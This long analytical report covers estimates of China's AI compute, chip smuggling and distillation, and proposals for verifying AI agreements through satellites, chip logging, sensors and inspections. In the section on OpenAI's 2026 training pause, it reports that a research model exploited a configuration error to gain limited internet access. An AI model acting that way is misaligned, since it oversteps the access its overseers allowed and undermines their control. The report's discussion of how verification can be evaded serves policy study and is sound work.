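If the figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, the answer is half as large. At Liu's growth rate, ChinaTalk's 1.8 million would have grown to about 2.8 million within six months, close to the official figure but well short of the institute's 3.6 million. But a total from local operators might leave out smuggled chips, since their owners have reason not to report them.

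Liu also said that China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. Horinger is one of the bigger ones, but on these estimates it holds only 2% to 5% of the compute inside the country. An observer would have to find many other buildings to check the total with satellite images.

### Smuggled chips

Satellite images can't distinguish smuggled Nvidia chips from legal ones, because both are housed in the same kind of building, but documents sometimes can. In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to report that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts, most of them at one compound in Xinjiang. Satellite images could confirm that the buildings existed. The documents identified the chips the companies planned to use, but did not prove that anyone had obtained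 that many.

*AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, gives smaller and firmer examples. A state research institute awarded a contract for four Nvidia A100s, which the United States has restricted since October 2022, to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University sought two restricted A800s and ten gaming cards to control container terminals remotely. Satellite images cannot reveal a purchase of four chips, but one that small hardly affects a national total.

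Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total from both ends of the smuggling trade. On the export side, Epoch AI added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations and found that nearly 300,000 H100e had allegedly been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of this. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. In the other, Bloomberg reported that a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own inspection found equipment equal to about 86,000. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

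They then had to guess how much smuggling had gone undetected. Their central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, which they based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Plausible detection rates range from 10% to 80%, and a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. After discounts for doubtful cases, this side of the estimate came to 530,000 H100e.

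The Chinese-side estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year, which gives 700,000 chips. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, with between a few hundred and 12,000 chips each. The combined estimate for both sides is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two sides check each other better than ChinaTalk's supply and demand estimates do, since a chip has to leave a legal supply chain and also reach a buyer. But some cases appear on both sides, and both estimates depend heavily on guesses about what reporters missed.

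### Compute rented abroad, and unknown users

Chinese companies can generally rent chips abroad legally under current American rules, so there are no indictments to use as evidence of how much they rent. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The low figure is based on reported deals, and the high one on the world's rentable compute minus American laboratories' share. King thinks the low end is more likely, but satellite images can't narrow the range.

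In the dispute over Kimi K3, the White House stated that Moonshot had trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If so, even a perfect map of every data centre in China would not have shown where the country's best model was trained.

In the United States, too, chip ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use some of them.

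DeepSeek reportedly plans to use a data centre in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Outsiders rarely know a data centre's intended user before it opens. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, citing Bloomberg, describes a site of about 1 GW that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. According to TechNode, DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there. At the speed Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's Building 6, that many chips would equal about 78,000 H100e, slightly less than Horinger has now.

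The information comes from unnamed sources, and Huawei may not be able to deliver the chips on time. If the site goes ahead, analysts can use satellite images to track its construction and cooling, but not to confirm TechNode's most useful detail, that DeepSeek intends to use these chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

### Sixteen times the compute, six and a half months ahead

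Even accurate totals would be an unreliable guide to how good China's models are. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that China's best models are only about six and a half months behind.

The size of the lag is fairly well supported. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The institute's figure is not independent evidence, because it uses the same index. A separate assessment by the American and British governments put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. All three estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and American companies may have better ones they have not released.

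The factor of 16 is less certain and easy to misquote. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes it as an advantage in total AI computing power, but 16 times the institute's figure of 4.6 million H100e would be 74 million, probably more than exists in the world. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, relays an Epoch AI estimate that 72% of the computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026 went to the United States and under 10% to China. That is a ratio of a little over seven, before counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.

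The institute estimates that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). According to the institute, China has made up six and a half of those months, mostly through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one.

The effect of distillation is therefore estimated by subtracting the observed lead from the expected one. The result depends on the compute ratio. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so an expected lead of 13 months implies a little over three months per doubling. If the true advantage were sevenfold, the same rate would predict a lead of about nine months, leaving less than three months to attribute to distillation. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else that helps Chinese developers.

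Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways to make up for a shortage of compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on other models' output. DeepSeek clearly invented some better methods for V3. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that a chip shortage hurts a whole industry more than any single training run. A company can still gather enough chips to train one good model even if the country lacks enough to serve everyone who wants to use it. In China, competition makes this harder because many developers divide up the supply.

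Distillation surely explains some of the gap, though. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that it saves Chinese developers compute as well as effort, because American data centres generate the training data. That compute counts towards the American total even though it improves a Chinese model. Once one Chinese developer has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model without querying an American one.

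China has rejected the American accusations of large-scale distillation, and its embassy called the claims about Moonshot "entirely unfounded". The denial is hard to accept for Chinese AI as a whole, because *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distil from leading models, including without their owners' consent. But those papers don't show that Moonshot used the technique for Kimi K3. The best evidence on that would be the American companies' records of who sent their models millions of queries. Satellite images and chip counts can't replace those records.

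## Proposals to find undeclared data centres

Suppose governments agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. Each would declare its AI data centres, and inspectors would check how the chips there were being used. A government that wanted to cheat could declare most of its sites and train a forbidden model at an undeclared one.

No such agreement exists, but several researchers have worked out how states might look for undeclared sites. This is harder than Epoch AI's task because the sites that matter most under an agreement are those whose owners don't want them found. Epoch AI's database misses much of the world's AI compute, but it is still useful because nobody relies on it to find every site.

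### Precedents from arms control

Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for the satellites and other sensors a state uses to check another state's compliance without entering its territory. Under the START treaties, which cut American and Russian nuclear forces, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, routinely compares satellite images with what governments have told it and uses the images to plan inspections.

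In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose adopting both practices for AI. They also cite the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used commercial satellite images to find new tunnelling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. This is encouraging, but analysts already knew where Lop Nur was, whereas they would have to find an undeclared data centre among thousands of similar buildings.

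### The proposed methods

The table combines proposals from Wasil and colleagues with those in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Wasil and colleagues count informants, customs data and bank records as "national technical means", a term arms controllers use more narrowly.

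| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optical satellites | Construction of data centres, chip factories and power lines | Unlikely to distinguish AI sites from other data centres, and may confuse them with factories |
| Thermal satellites | Buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because the chips never stop | A state may be able to conceal the heat |
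| Energy monitoring | Large, constant use of electricity | May catch only large violations |
| Customs data | Imports of chips beyond what declared sites need | Misses chips made at home |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments for chips and other equipment | Buyers can hide behind other companies |
| Underground sensing | Secret building below ground | Can't distinguish a data centre from other underground works |
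| Whistleblowers | The location and purpose of a secret site | A state can keep the staff small and stop them from talking |

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of optical satellites, thermal satellites, human sources and financial intelligence as "high", and think each would take less than a year to develop. But they doubt that an agreement could rely mainly on searching for secret data centres, because a state could probably hide AI chips among other computers or build sites that nobody notices. A high rating evidently does not mean that a method would find most hidden sites.

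Wasil and colleagues suggest using a site's energy consumption to estimate how much computing it has done. For example, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW. At the 35% utilisation DeepSeek reached on V3, they would perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 30 days, 2.7 times V3's training compute. But a bitcoin mine could also draw 10 MW, so the estimate requires knowing that the building contains AI chips. A state can also generate its own power, which would not appear in the grid's records.

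Import figures can show that chips are missing, as they reportedly did for about 50,000 Nvidia processors at the Singaporean company Megaspeed, but finding the chips requires a separate search.

Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent for rewarding whistleblowers. The commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement in 2016. The comparison is somewhat optimistic, because American law protects the people the commission rewards. An engineer at a secret state data centre would be informing on her own government, and might have to flee the country before she could collect the money.

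Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person interviews, in case a state stops its employees from contacting the inspectors. This would work at declared sites, but the inspectors would not have a list of the staff at an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking, and checking that they aren't working on secret projects. If several left their jobs at once and nobody could say where they had gone, that would be a clue like the one Flyorov found in the physics journals.

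### Whether large sites are hard to hide

Epoch AI argues that a site like Abilene would be very hard to keep secret. It covers 875 acres, and its cooling equipment is easy to spot. In July 2025 it had around 3,000 workers from several organisations, and vetting them all would be difficult. Epoch AI therefore thinks the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, is somewhat misleading.

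The size of the workforce is the weaker part of this argument. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and still kept its purpose from the American public, though not from Soviet spies. The cooling equipment is a better reason because satellites can photograph it, which was not possible in 1943.

Power lines can also help reveal undeclared data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that even public satellite images show the lines leading to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much electricity as a large data centre. It also says that buried lines are unlikely to supply any large data centre today. But if smelters and data centres have similar power lines, such a line is a reason to look more closely at a building, not enough to accuse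 anyone of hiding a data centre.

Evidence on the smallest sites that satellites can detect comes mainly from one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a procedure for deciding from images whether a building is a data centre. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites is a small sample, and a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16.

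There are good physical reasons to expect a change around 10 MW, though. *How to Catch a GPU* describes what an observer would see at data centres of three sizes.

| Site | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
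| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A row of large cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious, because a 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor and few small buildings have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But 3% of a million buildings is still 30,000, so an analyst would also have to look at the size of the towers.

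*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that observers can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is hiding them, sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e might escape detection, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Abilene, at about a million H100e, is ten times larger than that, so Epoch AI is probably right about sites of its size, but a state might not need one that big to break an agreement.

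### How small a site could break the rules

How long a hidden data centre would take to break an agreement depends on where the agreement sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposals that would prohibit training runs above a certain size. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Another proposal sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>, and two set it at 10<sup>27</sup>. The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit using H100s at 35% utilisation, the same as V3.

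| Chips | Power | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 33 days | 11 months | 92 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 33 days | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 8 hours | 3 days | 11 months |

A state would need a site with roughly 100,000 chips to break the highest limit within a year, and satellites would have a fair chance of finding it. It could break the lowest limit by using 1,000 chips for about a month in a building with the same chillers as a hospital. A strict limit may be safer if everyone obeys it, but it is much harder to enforce with satellites. The draft treaty would also require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and no satellite could find a group that small.

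A state could also split a training run across several smaller data centres. AI developers increasingly train a single model at several sites at once, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to get easier. In their example, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each do the work of one site with 100,000. Each would need around 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. If the arrangement cost 30% more, they think a government could easily afford it. If the extra 30% were time rather than money, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take 14 months instead of 11.

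When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it expected companies to keep training mostly in single data centres for the next two years, because sites were growing fast enough to make splitting the work unnecessary. The forecast was about companies that wanted the simplest way to train and had nothing to hide, whereas a state that was breaking an agreement would accept a good deal of inconvenience to avoid detection.

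Technical progress makes the search harder every year. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that, each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt and better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three. Together, these would cut the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. A model that needed a 100 MW site would need only a 10 MW site about 18 months later. If the agreement kept new chips out of secret sites, only the better methods would help, and the same reduction would take a little over two years. The estimates are rough, and the one for methods dates from 2024, but an agreement meant to last ten years could not rely on finding large buildings.

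### Nine real sites and a hundred false alarms

A detector that finds most of the hidden sites can still be nearly useless if it also flags many innocent buildings. Suppose that 10,000 buildings could be AI data centres and that 10 of them are undeclared sites. The detector finds 90% of the undeclared sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

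Only 9 of the 109 flagged buildings (8%) are undeclared sites. The detector correctly clears 99% of innocent buildings, but there are so many of them that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the undeclared sites it finds. Even if every government kept to the agreement, the detector would flag about 100 buildings.

The figure of 10,000 is realistic if small sites matter. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. The numbers have surely grown since, and they leave out bitcoin mines and factories. Still, an agreement that could ignore everything below 10 MW would leave far fewer candidates to check and far fewer false alarms.

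A second source of evidence helps a great deal, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The table assumes that the two sources are equally accurate and that inspectors act only when both flag a building. In the last row, the second source also flags half of the buildings that the first wrongly flagged.

| Evidence | Undeclared sites flagged | Innocent buildings flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
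|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Two independent sources | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Two sources with shared mistakes | 8 | 50 | 14% |

The last row is the likely result of combining satellite images with electricity records. A bitcoin mine has large cooling units, runs day and night, and uses a lot of power, so it would look suspicious in both. Customs data or a whistleblower would be a better second source, because a mine owner doesn't import thousands of AI chips. Requiring two sources also means that the inspectors in this example miss two undeclared sites instead of one.

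Inspectors eventually have to go inside the suspected buildings. New START, the most recent START treaty, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, checking all 109 buildings would take six years, long enough for a cheating state to finish its model and several more. Checking only the nine flagged by two independent sources would take six months.

An innocent government might still refuse an inspection, since some of the flagged buildings would probably hold its intelligence services' computers. The other parties would then have to decide whether the refusal was a sign of guilt. If innocent governments usually refuse too, a refusal is hardly evidence, and the same difficulty arises with missing research papers.

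### Looking for missing chips

Because of these problems, Scher and Thiergart conclude that states should mainly track AI chips rather than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Tracking chips would also spare the owners of most data centres an inspection, since most contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would still use satellites, which they think could work well if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered.

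If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement began. The draft treaty calls for finding those by collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. Its commentary argues that even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace.

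Sales records also let investigators know when their search is complete. If a country bought 500,000 chips and has declared 450,000, they know that 50,000 are missing, even if they don't know where those chips are. With satellite images alone, they could search the whole country, find nothing and still not know whether there was anything to find.

Current records are far from good enough to find undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Small companies are probably using most of these for ordinary purposes, but a million chips is ten times the number a state would need to exceed even the highest proposed limit within a year.

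### Who can get the images

The United States, China and Russia have their own spy satellites and would not need to buy images to check an agreement. Most other countries would have to buy them, as research institutes and journalists do. The IAEA also uses commercial images.

That access depends on governments as well as on price. Commercial satellite companies operate under government licences, and the American government can limit what its companies collect and sell. In March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to a service that supplied commercial images. A promise like the one in START would not prevent this, because it protects a state's satellites from interference but does not oblige companies to sell images.

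If sharp images of a country became unavailable, the public could still use free Sentinel-2 images to follow the construction of a data centre as large as the one in Abilene. But the 2,000-square-metre building of a 10 MW site would fill only about 20 pixels, too few to show the cooling equipment that might distinguish it from a warehouse.

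## Proposals to verify what known data centres are doing

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused training of its most capable models. One of its research models had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company wanted to tighten its security before continuing. Outsiders knew where many of OpenAI's chips were, but to check the claim they also needed to know whether those chips had stopped training its most capable models.

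### Eleven days without frontier training

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, the day it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For the 22 days in between, anyone who relied on the September announcement would have thought the pause was still on.

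No patent or technical report could have corrected them in time. Satellite images would not have helped much either, because chillers remove heat whether a chip is training a model or serving users. In October, OpenAI restarted only training and its own internal use of the models, so the chips serving customers had presumably kept running. OpenAI could also have used the idle chips for other work. During an earlier pause in August, it kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. Work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

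Even if OpenAI had switched off every chip used for frontier training, its power use might not have fallen by much. If final training runs still take about a tenth of its R&D compute, and R&D takes about half of the total, they use only around 5% of its compute, and data centres' average power consumption varies by more than that. The drop would be easier to see if the whole run was at one site and the chips were left idle.

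A power meter inside the building would reveal more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues suggest that power readings may be enough to tell AI development from deployment, but are too coarse to check a rule against one type of training. OpenAI's pause is especially hard to check because it covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computation goes into generating those attempts, which is inference, the same process used in deployment.

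The pause was probably real. OpenAI had admitted to the embarrassing incident behind it, and many employees would have known if the announcement was false. But The Tribune and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) both rely on OpenAI for the date of the restart. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of AI, had each sent a researcher into the company that summer. Their review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents ended on 11 August, almost six weeks before the pause.

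### Snapshots of a model in training

To check such a claim, an inspector would need a record of what the chips had been computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips themselves store this record. While a chip trains a model, its memory holds some of the model's weights, or parameters. The weights change at every training step, so their values depend on the training data, the order of the data and the developer's settings. Two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same values for millions of weights.

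At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly stop the work and save a snapshot of the weights to the owner's storage. It would also calculate a hash of the snapshot, a short code that anyone can recompute from the same data but that no other data will match in practice. The firmware would save this hash where the owner can't change it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just before it. A snapshot may hold up every other chip in the run, so Shavit wants as few as possible. In his examples, each chip takes one every ten days on average.

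The developer would keep a training transcript of the data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. For every hash that inspectors find on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript that led to it. The inspectors would then repeat only a few stretches of the run, because repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original. For each stretch, they would start from one saved copy, train it on the recorded data, and check that the result is close to the next saved copy. It won't match exactly, because of small differences in how the hardware behaves.

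Once they accept a transcript, inspectors can work out how much compute the run used and what data went into it. They can also test the finished model. They could therefore enforce quite specific rules, such as a limit on reinforcement learning for writing code. Shavit suggests that chips could take snapshots during inference too. If the weights on a chip matched those of a released model, inspectors could believe the owner's claim that the chip was serving customers.

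### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip, because a large training run uses thousands of them and one incriminating snapshot is enough. If they choose chips at random, then

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − share of chips used)<sup>chips inspected</sup>

Suppose 1% of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors check 300. The chance that the sample includes at least one chip from the run is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. A sample of 300 works about as well for a million chips as for 100,000, provided the run used 1% of them. If it used a smaller share, the inspectors have to check more chips.

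| Share of chips in the forbidden run | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

This assumes that every chip in the run took a snapshot. With one every ten days on average, the share of chips that have taken at least one after a given number of days is

1 − e<sup>−days/10</sup>

After 30 days, 95% of the chips would have a snapshot, and inspectors who checked 300 chips would have a 94% chance of catching a banned run. After 11 days, the length of OpenAI's pause, only 67% would have one. If OpenAI had secretly kept 1% of its chips on a banned run throughout the pause, the same check would have had about an 87% chance of catching it. For a three-day run, the chance would be 54%.

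A snapshot from early in a run may also fail to prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit's proposal therefore guarantees detection only for runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. To catch smaller violations, inspectors can set their own threshold at half the legal limit, but they would then have to check more chips.

He also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor AI chips worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At full speed, around 1,300 chips, or 0.013% of the total, could finish the run in 30 days. A 90% chance of detecting it would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world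 now has about 20 million AI chips, so with his other assumptions unchanged the staff would have to double, which an international agency could still afford.

### Complete registers and honest logs

The 95% depends on a complete register of chips. Inspectors cannot catch a forbidden run on unregistered chips, however many registered chips they check. To build the register, Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, as in the proposals for finding undeclared data centres, and entering each chip's serial number and owner in an international directory. Owners would report sales and breakages, and inspectors would confirm that each chip they selected was still where the directory listed it.

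The logs also have to be accurate. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited time alone with a chip can probably defeat its security, but he argues that most ways of doing so visibly damage the chip. An inspector who finds the damage has caught the owner, even if the log shows nothing wrong. This argument is weaker if the chipmaker is helping to cheat. A government could order a domestic company to hide a flaw in the firmware, and the chip would then show no damage.

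Shavit would exempt a share of chips from logging until someone finds a simple way for the firmware to distinguish training from scientific work, such as climate modelling, that uses the same chips. His scheme can therefore only show that no forbidden training took place on the rest. Chips sold before the scheme began are another gap, since many lack the necessary security features.

The transcripts are the least finished part of Shavit's proposal. An earlier method, called proof of learning, lets a developer show that a model is its own by producing the training record, but researchers later found ways to fake such records. Shavit needs a stronger method, because a cheating developer would know the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake than the training itself cost. He calls finding a secure method an open problem.

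Shavit suggests ways to make faking harder. Developers could have to log a hash of their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know what the weights will be at the next snapshot. They could also have to start every run from random weights made with a known formula, which would stop them presenting one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. But in some reinforcement learning the data don't exist until the model has generated them, so a developer can't commit to them in advance. Shavit sees no obvious way round this. It would have been a problem in September 2026, when OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning.

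### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, including Lennart Heim, one of the two sceptics about satellite images, assume that any single method might fail. They divide verification into four tasks: checking that a developer's account of its work is accurate, that the work it describes is allowed, that it did nothing else at its declared data centres, and that it has no undeclared ones. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so a system is only about as reliable as its weakest part.

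They propose six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What it observes | What has to come first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, models and data each chip uses | Secure designs that leading chipmakers adopt | Chips already in use may be easy to hack |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | The taps, and software to interpret the data | Encryption and the sheer volume of data |
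| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | The sensors, and models linking readings to work done | Small violations are lost in measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Protection for staff and regular contact with inspectors | A few loyal accomplices may keep quiet |
| Interviews | What employees reveal when questioned | Agreed limits on the questions | Staff may lie convincingly |
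| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked computers | Little that major powers don't already have | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first layer includes schemes like Shavit's, in which a chip would sign certificates stating which code and data had produced a result, and count them so that the owner couldn't delete one unnoticed. This layer is potentially the most precise, but it depends on hardware whose security record Baker and colleagues describe as mixed at best. Researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its rival AMD's features in 2024. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. There are now about five times as many AI chips in the world.

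Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both sides can examine. Data can move between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so taps would have to take samples. Data move between individual chips roughly ten times as fast, and inspectors would need to modify some of the most advanced parts of the machine to read them. Taps are also useless if the data are encrypted and the owner won't share the key. One of the security features in the first layer encrypts data in this way, so the two layers could interfere with each other.

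Sensors are simpler. Inspectors would use them to estimate how much computing a site had done in total, then check whether the declared work accounted for it. They would also repeat random parts of the declared work on their own chips to confirm that it was real. But if the estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s could be wrong by 10%, the owner could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about a month at the utilisation DeepSeek reached on V3. Sensors could therefore enforce a high limit but not a low one.

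The other three layers depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. A government that broke the rules would have to keep a group like that quiet or use a smaller one. Fewer people may be needed as AI does more of the work, though Baker and colleagues point out that some human leaders and data-centre staff would probably remain.

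### What happens if a layer fails

Taps and sensors can still work if a chip's security features fail, because neither depends on the chip's own reports. If sensors are too imprecise, a good chip log could supply the missing detail. The layers based on people need no new hardware, and they also protect the technical layers, since engineers who tamper with a chip may talk about it.

As with alarms about undeclared sites, the benefit of several layers depends on their failing for different reasons. If three layers each have an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures are unrelated, at least one will catch it 87.5% of the time. If a single weakness causes all their failures, the chance is still 50%. Taps and sensors share one such weakness, because inspectors would analyse the results of both on computers that each side has to trust. Baker and colleagues also concede that the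 first layer is not fully independent. It deals with undeclared sites by using chips that refuse to do forbidden work, but somebody has to find the factories and the older chips before this restriction can cover every chip.

They think whistleblower programmes are ready to set up now, and that all three layers based on people could offer some assurance at short notice. For the technical layers, they recommend starting with research and pilot projects, then having world-class security experts try to break them, and only then manufacturing. They expect cheats could get round the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Funding has been small. In 2024, one fund granted $4.1 million for research on such verification hardware, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimated cost of a single building at Abilene.

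To verify a pause at one American company, inspectors could start by asking the engineers who run the training jobs whether they had stopped, and comparing their answers. Interviews would be less useful between rival governments, because staff who answered honestly would face the same dangers as whistleblowers.

### Locating chips and asking the landlord

A register shows where chips are supposed to be. Inspectors could check this in person, or a trusted server could send a chip a message and use the response time to calculate the farthest away it could be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. A chip smuggled to Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to answer.

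An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. It is easier to cheat by copying the secret key that identifies the chip and having another device in Singapore answer. Location checks therefore depend on the same hardware security as Shavit's logs. They also don't show what the chip is computing. They would help against smuggling and keep the register accurate, but would not have shown whether OpenAI was training a model.

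The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, called for exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. It would also have required sellers to tell the US government if they learned that somebody had diverted their chips.

Cloud providers can supply another kind of evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and their landlords know how many chips each customer has and for how long. From this, a government can calculate the most training a customer could have done. For example, a company that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days cannot exceed

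10,000 × 2.59 million seconds × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

in 16-bit arithmetic. If the legal limit is 10<sup>27</sup>, nobody needs to investigate that customer any further. A customer could split its work among several providers, though, so someone would have to combine their reports.

Baker and colleagues would also use such reports to decide whom to blame for a violation. They think a cloud provider should normally notice a violation on its own chips before an international inspector does. If the provider reports it, the customer is probably responsible, but if not, the provider may be involved as well.

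In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement to report training runs. Even with such a rule, a provider might not have been able to confirm OpenAI's pause. It could have reported that its chips were busy, but the customer decides what the chips run and may keep that confidential.

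### Trade secrets, spying and unready hardware

A developer's weights and training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and a transcript contains all of them. Shavit argues that inspectors never need to see the transcript. The developer would first hand over only hashes. Later it would load the real files onto a small group of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The inspectors' programs would run there and release little more than a pass or a fail. Developers who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site after removing the storage.

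Baker and colleagues propose similar arrangements and describe an early trial in which the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on confidential safety tests. They also suggest that AI systems might one day act as auditors. An AI auditor could follow up suspicious findings as a human would, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards.

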